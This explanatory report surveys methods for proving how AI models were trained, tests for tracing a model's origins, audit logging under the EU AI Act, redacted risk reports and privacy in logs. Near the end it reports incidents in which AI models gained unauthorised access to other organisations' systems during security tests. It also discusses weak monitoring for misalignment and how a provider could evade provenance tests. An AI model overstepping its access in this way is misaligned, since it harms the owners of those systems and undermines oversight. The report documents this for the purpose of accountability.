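3. It proves each sum in rounds. In every round the verifier supplies a random number, and the trainer's reply halves the number of remaining terms. A sum of 1,048,576 terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total has a negligible chance of surviving them all.
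4. It shows that the numbers in the proof agree with the commitments.

The proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2024 that the latest system needed 22 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network, on a batch of 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 15 minutes per step for the same system. Proving time varies greatly with the technique. Liu and Sharma report that *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, takes less than a second per step for a network with 10 million weights.

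Provers can now handle much larger models if the trainer only fine-tunes a small adapter. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single training steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights in 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, and anyone could check the proof in under four seconds. Each step used just one training example, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. If every step needed new commitments, 1,000 steps would take about nine days to prove at the slowest of these times.

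*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, lists 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs as its fastest figure for fine-tuning. The figure comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), whose proofs also cover rules about which data the trainer may use. The survey doesn't give the model's size, so Liao and colleagues' result is the better guide to what is possible with a large model. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving one of those steps takes about a thousand times as long as running it. None of the systems they list has proved the full training of a large language model from scratch.

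Secure hardware is therefore practical for ordinary use, while zero-knowledge proofs make sense mainly when the parties can't agree on a chip maker to trust. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proofs still reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving only how well the finished model predicts certain texts. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses the texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the calculation that the researchers measured took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted. An unusually good prediction of a text may suggest that the model was trained on it, but the proof does not cover the training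 data.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it establishes | What the verifier must assume | Largest model tested | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning with exact re-runs (Srivastava and colleagues) | The declared data and settings produce exactly these weights | The auditor is honest and has enough computing power | 117 million weights | The auditor repeats the whole run |
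| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | The model probably trained on most of the declared data, in the declared order | Models briefly overfit, and the trainer has no better way to cheat | 1 billion for the memorisation pattern, 124 million for most simulated deceptions | 1.3% of training, plus any re-runs |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Which exact texts the training did and did not use, with a small chance of missing a few false steps | The trainer cannot tamper with the recorder | 2.02 billion for cost, 100 million for detection | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
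| Secure hardware (Guo and colleagues) | The stated code turned the stated inputs into the stated outputs | The chip and its maker are trustworthy | 124 million | Under 12% |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | Each fine-tuning step is correct for the committed data and weights | The cryptography is sound | 13 billion, adapters only | About 1,000 times the length of the step |

### What stays unproved

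Even a perfect proof for mortgage-ft-3 could show only that the model came from the transcripts behind a particular fingerprint, not that the bank obtained the calls lawfully, that the callers had agreed to this use, or that the bank had described the transcripts correctly. The methods in the table take the declared data as given. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about programs that fetch data from the web. Secure computing can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining.

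Guo and colleagues can show that a filter for personal information ran on the whole dataset, but not that it found every name. They do not try to detect data that someone corrupted before training began. A record of the training text also doesn't establish who or what wrote that text. If the bank had distilled another company's model, the certificate would contain fingerprints of that model's answers but nothing to identify their source.

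Like the bank's PROV graph, a proof of fine-tuning doesn't cover how the base model was trained unless the provider supplies its own proof. Liu and Sharma allow training to start from existing weights, and assume the verifier would notice if someone had hidden a lot of information in those weights.

An auditor would still have to examine contracts and consent records. A proof of the training data would make this work more useful, because the auditor could request the records for every call in the certificate and be fairly confident that the bank had not trained the model on many other calls.

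All the methods in the table require preparation before training starts, so they cannot show which existing image generators used LAION-5B unless the developers kept the necessary records at the time.

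## The case for testing models and outputs for their origins

An investigator who has a finished model can test it even without reliable records. Training leaves measurable traces in a model's weights and answers, and derived models inherit many of them. Most of these tests need no preparation by the developer, and a company can't defeat them by deleting a file or leaving a field blank.

Missing records are common, as the counts on Hugging Face show, and even careful records can be wrong. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia language models with unusually full documentation so that others could study how training works. The documentation lists two versions of each model, one trained on a large dataset and one on a "deduped" copy without the repeated documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the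 model with 2.8 billion weights labeled "deduped" and found no trace of the deduped data's order. The model instead matched the order of the full dataset, and chance would produce such a close match only about once in 10⁶⁰ tries, so the label is almost certainly wrong.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes another error, in variants of a small Pythia model that supposedly began training from different random weights. The first saved copies differed from the original model, but one training step later their weights matched the original's exactly. A hash or signature would not have exposed either mistake, because the files were authentic.

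### Comparing a suspect's answers with a parent's

A black-box test uses only a model's answers, so it also works on a model that runs on another company's servers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. A derived model should therefore continue sentences in the same way as its parent more often than unrelated models do. Their test works as follows:

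1. Prepare up to 3,000 unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Give each sentence to the suspect model, the candidate parent and a set of control models that are not the suspect's parents. Record the first token of each reply.
3. Calculate the share of sentences on which the suspect and the candidate parent agree, μ = (matching tokens) / (sentences). Do the same for the suspect and each control model.
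4. Conclude that the suspect derives from the candidate only if μ is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with every control. The thresholds keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

The controls are necessary because unrelated models often agree. Among the small base models in the study, a pair of models gave the same token for 33% of sentences on average, and two sizes of GPT-2 did so for 64%. In an invented example, a suspect model agrees with its candidate parent on 62% of 1,000 sentences and with the closest control on 45%. The gap is more than seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

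Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 popular models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. One benchmark had ten well-known base models and 100 models fine-tuned from them. The other had 383 derived and 148 independent models, but its labels are less certain because the researchers identified some of the derived models from their names or the similarity of their weights. With 3,000 sentences, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct (precision), and the test identified 80–90% of the derived models (recall).

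On the second benchmark, using 2,000 sentences instead of 500 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough sentences, even a slight similarity becomes statistically significant, and two models can be slightly similar for other reasons, such as overlapping training data.

### How many accusations would be wrong

Precision depends heavily on the mix of suspects. Most models in both benchmarks really were derived from one of the candidates. A company that screened a whole website for copies of its model might find that only 1 in 100 was. To work out what would happen then, we need the false-positive rate, the share of independent models that the test wrongly accuses. It can be estimated from the second benchmark's results with 2,000 sentences:

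- The test identified 77% of the 383 derived models, or about 295.
- Those 295 made up 92% of all accusations, so there were about 321 accusations, 26 of them wrong.
- If all 26 concerned the 148 independent models, the false-positive rate was about 17%.

Here is the result for 10,000 suspects:

| | Derived | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 100 | 9,900 |
| Accused | 77 | 1,683 |

About 96% of the accusations would be wrong. The 17% rate is an upper estimate, because some of the 26 errors may have been derived models that the test matched with the wrong parent. Even if the errors were spread evenly over all 531 models, the rate would be about 5%, and more than 85% of the accusations would still be wrong.

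A positive result is more likely to be correct if the investigator already suspects one particular parent, since a false alarm then has to point to that parent. When Nikolić and colleagues tested pairs of models and suspected parents, half of them true and half false, precision was close to 100%, but they picked the false parents at random. In practice, people tend to suspect a parent because the two models behave alike, and such pairs are the hardest to judge.

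Kuditipudi and colleagues, for example, compared two Pythia models that EleutherAI had trained separately on nearly the same data. The two agreed on 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with a model fine-tuned from it on only 77%. Nikolić and colleagues' test would classify the two independent models as parent and child. The prompts came from the models' training data, which may have increased the agreement.

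### Shared wrong answers

Comparing the next word also works poorly when the suspect is a chatbot, because the chat software adds its own text around each question, which can change the first word of the reply even though the model is the same. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using multiple-choice questions. The method is to check for the same unusual mistakes, as a teacher might to detect copying in an exam.

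The investigator starts with 3,000 questions from a public collection and puts the answer options in several orders. A question is useful if the parent keeps choosing the same wrong answer with some confidence and an unrelated model usually doesn't. The investigator selects the best 40 questions and asks the suspect each one in four orders. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the parent's mistake. The investigator needs the parent's probabilities for each option to select the questions, but needs only text replies from the suspect.

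In one demonstration, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made the same choice as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba trained separately, matched the parent on only 10. On 40 random questions the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the tuned version and 21 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, drawn from a set of 56 models. They set the threshold so that 1% of the unrelated pairs would trigger a false alarm. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4%. Much of the difference came from the chat software. When every model received plain text, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best of the older methods detected 81.6%.

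For the 10,000 suspects above, a 1% false-positive rate would mean 88 correct accusations and 99 wrong ones. This is a great improvement, but a company that sued everyone the test flagged would still be wrong in most cases. The 1% is uncertain, because it corresponds to only six or seven of the 672 unrelated pairs. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, but the questions are public, so a provider could train its model to answer them differently.

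### Traces of the training order

A developer who knows the order in which a model saw its training data can run a test with far fewer false alarms. Like Choi and colleagues' check on declared training data, the test relies on a model's memory of a text fading after the model trains on it, so a finished model tends to predict later examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this palimpsestic memorisation, after old parchments on which traces of erased writing remain under the new text.

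They reasoned that a derived model should inherit the pattern, and they measure it as

ρ(log *P*(*x*ᵢ) − log *P*₀(*x*ᵢ), *t*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is a passage from the parent's training data, *t*ᵢ is its position in the training order, and *P* is the probability that the suspect assigns to the passage. *P*₀ is the probability from an independent reference model. Subtracting it corrects for the fact that some passages are easy for any model to predict. The symbol ρ stands for the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists have the same order, −1 if they have opposite orders and about 0 if they are unrelated. If four successive passages have differences of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, the correlation is 0.8. Real correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a great many passages.

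Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model that somebody else trained independently has no connection with that random order. Any correlation between the model and the order is therefore due to chance, and statisticians can calculate exactly how likely it is. This holds even if the two models learned from the same documents, a situation that makes the next-word test unreliable.

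Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models with 1 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuned from Pythia or from OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. At that threshold, a developer could screen 10,000 suspect models and expect practically no false accusations, provided the shuffling was random.

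The investigator needs the parent's training passages in their original order and the suspect's probabilities for those passages. The Pythia tests used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each, or 6.4 million tokens, and most of the OLMo tests used a million passages. The researchers estimate that a test would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The test sizes given here come from the paper's appendix. The main text counts tokens instead of passages, which does not fit the cost estimate.

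If the suspect model returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities from how often it continues a passage correctly. This worked for one OLMo model with a single reply to each of 3 million passages, though the evidence was weaker, since such a result would occur by chance about 1 time in 6,000.

Few outsiders can run the test, because most companies don't disclose their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could release the order of one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

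They also tried to identify a model from text alone, such as a social media account's posts. One method counts phrases that the text shares with each stage of the parent's training. It typically needed about 1.3 million tokens to reach statistical significance, far more than most accounts ever post. The other method repeats the last part of the parent's training with the data in new orders, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained versions. For an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens were typically enough, but results varied widely and the developer has to pay for the extra training.

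### Comparing the weights

Investigators who have both models' weights can compare the weights one by one, but a company could easily defeat this test by shuffling the neurons inside a copied model, which moves the weights around without changing any of the model's answers. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying pairs of weight matrices.

A typical language model is a stack of blocks. In a simple block, one matrix, *W*_in, feeds the signal into a layer of neurons, and another, *W*_out, brings it back out. If *P* is the matrix that shuffles the neurons, the copied model contains *PW*_in and *W*_out*P*ᵀ. Their product is

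*W*_out*P*ᵀ*PW*_in = *W*_out*W*_in,

because *P*ᵀ reverses the shuffling. The product, *M*, is the same as before.

Products from unrelated models still have something in common, because training strengthens the diagonal of *M* in all of them. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal value and keep

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)*I*,

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the *d* diagonal entries and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They compare the two models' versions of *R* block by block and average the results. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical, and unrelated models score close to 0.

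In a comparison with Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, that model's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tuned model, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape all scored below 0.001. In a separate test with small models, three that were trained on a parent model's answers but had none of its weights scored 0.002 on average.

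The gap between related and unrelated models is striking, but a sample of seven independent models can, on its own, formally guarantee only that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 8. The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't be used to tell which model is the parent.

Both models must have the same number of layers and the same width. That excludes SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers built it from Mistral-7B by increasing the number of layers from 32 to 48. *FNF* (2026) proposes a fingerprint for such cases and reports that it works across models of different sizes.

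The four tests suit investigators with different kinds of access:

| Test | Needed from the parent | Needed from the suspect | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next words (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers | Answers | A varied set of controls |
| Shared mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Probabilities of answers | Answers | One unrelated model |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Training passages in order | Probabilities, or many answers | A similar reference model |
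| Weights (Thakur and Khoury) | Weights | Weights | Independent models of the same shape |

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Sometimes the question is about a single answer. If BankGPT told a customer about a fee that the bank abolished years ago, the reviewers would want to know which call transcript or policy document it learned this from. The clearest definition of a document's influence is how much the answer would change if the bank removed the document and trained the model again. But nobody can repeat the training for every document, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions:

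influence = *g*_answerᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_document.

Each *g* is a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error on a text would change if each weight increased slightly. *H* describes how the gradients change as the weights move, and its inverse adjusts the comparison. The simplest version leaves out *H*, multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. In a toy model with two weights, suppose the answer's gradient is (2, −1). A transcript with gradient (3, −1) has an influence of 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, so training on it made the answer more likely. A transcript with gradient (1, 2) has an influence of 0.

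A real model has billions of weights, so storing a gradient for every document takes enormous space. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) first shrink each gradient and then replace it with the product of two much smaller matrices. A 100-by-100 table, for instance, can shrink from 10,000 numbers to 200. The method needs up to 20 times less storage than an earlier one of similar quality. They used it to estimate influence for Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, and believe they are the first to build a reusable index of gradients for a model that large.

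The index covers 3.8 million examples used for fine-tuning, but not the far larger dataset used for the original training. *STRIDE* (2026) covers the original training data, but only for models with up to 1.38 billion weights and 18.2 billion tokens of training text. The calculation took 9.9 hours for the largest model.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates point to the right documents. They trained small models twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical rule, then checked whether the sentences estimated to be most influential were among those they had removed.

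The results were mixed. For one grammatical rule, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the construction in question, but for another only 30% did. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts that connect two things, such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both things and 66% mentioned just one.

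### Why a matching passage is not proof

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for OLMo models. It highlights parts of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data and links to the documents that contain them. The search requires an index of the training data, which usually only the developer can build. Kuditipudi and colleagues' index of less than a fifth of Pythia's training data took up 258 GB.

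A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document, but not that it would have answered differently without it. The same sentence may appear in hundreds of other documents, or the model may have put it together from common phrases. BankGPT could also have copied a fee from the product catalogue it looked up during the conversation, even if an old transcript contained the same sentence. And the search would miss a document that the model had paraphrased.

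An experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues gives some idea of how often a model can learn a fact without its obvious sources. Their model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts that the text supported well. They removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, then trained a new model. Of the 660 or so facts the first model had learned, the new one failed on 261 but still answered about 400 correctly. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses, but with about 32 options on average, guessing can't explain most of them. For those facts, an investigator who found a sentence with the right answer would have been wrong to call it the cause.

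### Marks in the output

Developers can also mark outputs as they produce them. To watermark text, software slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and a detector with the key checks whether those words appear too often to be a coincidence. A content credential is a signed record, attached to a file, of which software made or edited it, but a screenshot of the file doesn't include the credential. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that someone who runs a model on their own computer can skip the watermarking, and that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks from the base model. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin, providers have had to do so since 2 August 2026 for systems released on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 for older ones. The mark has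 to show that the content is artificial, but not which version of which model made it, so BankGPT's reviewers could not have used it to answer their first question.

### What a positive result leaves open

A test gives a probability or a score, and people can easily read too much into it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a false positive can cause legal and reputational harm, and that a Stemma score should not be the only basis for an accusation. Thakur and Khoury also want investigators to combine their own score with release records and human review. A positive result may be most useful as a reason to demand the records. A regulator with a strong match could ask the company for its training logs, a request that would be much harder to justify on a hunch.

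Each of the four tests also requires the investigator to start with a candidate parent or a list of them. If the real parent is a model that its developer never released, an outsider can't include it, and the test may find nothing or identify a closely related model. A model made by merging others can also have several parents. Nikolić and colleagues found that the choice of control models matters a great deal too. With only four controls picked at random, precision on their second benchmark fell below 10%.

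None of the four tests starts from a dataset alone, so they would not have given the Stanford researchers a list of models trained on LAION-5B. The researchers could have searched for models derived from one known to have been trained on the dataset, such as Stable Diffusion. But the results above are all for language models and small experimental networks, not image generators.

A test of the model also can't explain what people decided. The bank's reviewers could test mortgage-ft-3 to confirm that it came from the approved base model, which would rule out a secret substitution. But the test would not detect the change to the untested prompt template, because the template was not part of the model's weights. The reviewers could learn about the expired waiver only from the bank's records or staff.

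## The case that records alone do not bring accountability

Suppose BankGPT's audit trail is complete and unaltered, and a test has confirmed the origin of mortgage-ft-3. The reviewers still have to establish why the customer received bad advice and who should be held accountable. Critics doubt that more logging would help much with either question. They argue that records show the order of events but not their causes, and omit most of what people did. Outsiders can rarely read the records, and wider access would expose private conversations.

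### Sequence and cause

According to the trail, the bank replaced template P-7 with the untested P-8 on 6 May, and the customer received the advice on 27 May. This sequence does not show that P-8 was to blame. P-7 might have led to the same advice, the catalogue might have contained a wrong rate, or the customer might have mistyped her income. Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail can verify a sequence of events without showing that one caused another.

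According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the AI Act's most precise category for attributing a failure is that a high-risk system did not meet a whole section of the Act's requirements. Such a finding would not distinguish a bad template from a bad catalogue.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a broader version of the argument in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They list ten reasons why seeing inside a system may not enable people to understand and govern it, as those who call for transparency tend to assume it will. An organisation with nothing to fear from its critics can disclose its failings and carry on. It can also bury the important documents among thousands of others. The system may change faster than anyone can study it, and even its builders may not understand it. Ananny and Crawford argue that investigators should examine the staff and institutions around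 a system as well as its software.

Records do make it possible to test for causes, though. The bank could put the customer's questions to mortgage-ft-3 1,000 times with each template and keep everything else the same. Suppose the advice is unsuitable in 150 runs with P-8 and in 30 runs with P-7 (the numbers are invented). Then at most 30 of the 150 bad answers would have been bad anyway, so the new template made the difference in at least

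(150 − 30) / 150 = 80%

of them, leaving aside sampling error. This is good evidence against P-8, though not certainty about the one answer the customer received. The bank would need the model, both templates and the catalogue as they were on 27 May, and without the trail it might not know which templates to compare.

Experiments on the model cannot explain the staff's decisions, but the trail at least gives the reviewers names and dates for their interviews. Because it includes approvals and waivers, it already covers some of the staff and institutions that Ananny and Crawford want investigators to examine. Their point about power is harder to address with a better log, because even a perfect account of the failure may change nothing if the compliance department cannot suspend BankGPT or discipline anyone.

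### What people did around the system

Most logs cover what the system did: inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to other software, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Many serious failures come from confusion over the system's role, from tasks that people delegate badly, or from supervisors who do not supervise. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum log with six kinds of entry. Here is what each might contain for BankGPT, with invented details:

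| Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | BankGPT offered to pass the customer to a loan officer; she declined |
| Declared and observed role | Approved to explain mortgages; in this conversation it recommended one |
| Oversight checkpoints | A supervisor was due to read 50 conversations that week and opened three |
| Repair episodes | The customer corrected a misunderstanding about her job; BankGPT did not revise its advice |
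| Grounding signals | BankGPT looked up the current rate but never confirmed her income |
| Final decision ownership | The customer chose the product; no loan officer reviewed the choice before she applied |

The second row would have helped the reviewers most, because an ordinary log would contain the text of the advice without marking it as a recommendation. But a person or another program has to read and classify the conversation to fill in that row, so the entry is a judgement and may be wrong.

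The paper illustrates the proposal with a made-up hiring process and a real dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and denied liability for the information its chatbot gave. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

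The case suits the paper's argument because the parties disagreed about the chatbot's role, not about what it said. But Moffatt, the passenger, had kept a screenshot, and the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website without needing an interaction trace. A clear rule about responsibility helped Moffatt more than a better log could have.

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Article 12 already requires such entries. The ICML paper considers logs of system events insufficient for compliance in these settings. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and sees a stronger basis for demanding more in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. That reading fits the Act better. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that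 logging and oversight are separate duties, so a company can fulfil one and neglect the other. The European standard may not settle the matter, because *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the official request for it refers back to Article 12.

Agents widen the gap between records and accountability because they act on people's behalf without asking at each step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds that the traces agents leave mainly help developers reproduce faults. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, whether the message contained private data or who can retract it. A booking log may record a ticket purchase without showing whether the traveller saw the final fare.

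Supporters of logging can accept all of this and add the missing fields. *Agentic process evidence* quotes an OWASP security standard under which logs of critical actions should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that stores each reviewer's name, decision and comments, and links them to the automated decision under review.

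However, an approval in a log proves only that someone pressed a button. If a doctor approves a NoteAssist draft four seconds after opening it, the timestamps are strong evidence that the doctor did not read it, but forty seconds would prove little either way. Staff who know that managers check these times can leave the window open while they do something else. The surveys mentioned earlier suggest that some would, since people admitted to adjusting records kept for accountability. The extra entries are most useful for exposing the worst cases, such as a supervisor who never opened the conversations.

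### Who may read the records

The people harmed by a system usually can't read its logs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that Article 21 of the AI Act lets a national authority demand logs from a provider if the authority gives reasons, though the Act rarely specifies what the logs must contain. BankGPT's customer could use EU data protection law to request a copy of her own conversation, but not the waiver or the suitability test results, because they contain no data about her.

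The withheld part of a record can change how a reader judges the rest. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. The report argues, among other things, that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, the AI safety organisation, read the internal version. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low. But examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public version could not have discovered this.

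The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it said a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it made the result sound further from two than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

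Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let trusted outsiders read what it withholds from the public. It wants these evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models and financially independent of the company. In October 2026, it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

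The terms on which such outsiders may publish matter as much as what they see. When Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review, Anthropic could veto it or redact any part, though it did neither. METR set out its preferred terms that same month. Under them, a company may still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) severely tested these terms, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers learn that METR's conclusion depends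 on evidence they cannot see, and have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

Redactions are not always so damaging. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared an earlier report with and without its redactions and found them justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions. An outsider who has read both versions of a report can tell the public whether its redactions are damaging.

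A company can also discover something in its records while preparing them for an outsider. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had held a record of it for about seven months without knowing what the record contained. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for a model to review, and the review found no other cases as serious.

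These arrangements exist because the companies agreed to them. Anthropic signed an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, but it still decides what to redact. An authority acting under Article 21 does not need the company's consent, though it may lack METR's expertise. Expert assessors working under a regulator's powers would answer the critics better than either arrangement does now.

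### Private conversations in the logs

Wider access puts privacy at risk, because the logs that would best explain a decision also contain the most private information. The customer may have told BankGPT about her salary, a divorce or an illness. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and to keep it no longer than necessary. An investigator would prefer the bank to keep everything, since nobody can know in advance which conversation will lead to a complaint. Data protection law overrides the AI Act's minimum retention period where the two conflict, but the bank still has to work out how long is necessary.

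A copyright case extended this conflict to millions of people. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for using its articles, and along with other publishers it wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had reproduced for users. On 13 May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them for most users, including people who had nothing to do with the case. The court rejected OpenAI's privacy objections.

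The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. The court also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. A court can thus suspend a company's promise to delete logs, and in this case it put the needs of a lawsuit above the wishes of users who had no part in it and wanted their chats deleted.

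Strict privacy controls can also make faults harder to diagnose. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of its Claude models' answers worse. One of them occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In a postmortem published that September, the company explained that its controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported. The controls protected users' privacy but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports and asked people to keep sending them, but it did not propose loosening the controls.

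Employees have privacy interests too. A log detailed enough to show how long each doctor spent on a draft can also be used to monitor doctors. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users, and they want access to the logs to be proportionate and auditable.

### Hashes in place of text

One remedy is to log a hash of each message instead of the message itself. If the customer later produces her saved copy, the bank can hash it and compare the result with the log. But a single extra space in the copy would prevent a match, and if she has lost her copy, the hash alone is useless to the reviewers.

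Hashing also fails to hide short or predictable messages, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result. If BankGPT asks a customer whether she has ever missed a mortgage payment, and the log contains a hash of her reply, an employee can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches.

The same attack works on longer messages that follow a pattern. Suppose she wrote a sentence stating her salary. If the salary is a whole number of euros up to €200,000, and there are 1,000 common ways of phrasing the sentence, there are about 200 million candidates. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second would try them all in under four minutes. A long, unusual message is safe from this attack because nobody could list enough candidates to include it.

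The bank can prevent such guessing by mixing a long random number into each hash:

*h* = SHA-256(*r*, *m*),

where *m* is the message and *r* is a random number of, say, 128 bits, drawn afresh for each message. An attacker would now have to guess *r* as well, out of 2¹²⁸ possibilities. This works only if the bank stores *r* away from the hash, for example with the full text in a restricted log. An employee who can read both is back to trying "yes" and "no".

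The random number also helps with deletion. After erasing the text and *r*, the bank can keep the old hash in the audit trail so that the chain remains unbroken, and nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the text. But the bank can no longer use it to check the customer's saved copy, unless it gave her *r* along with the answer.

### Redaction, restricted access and deletion

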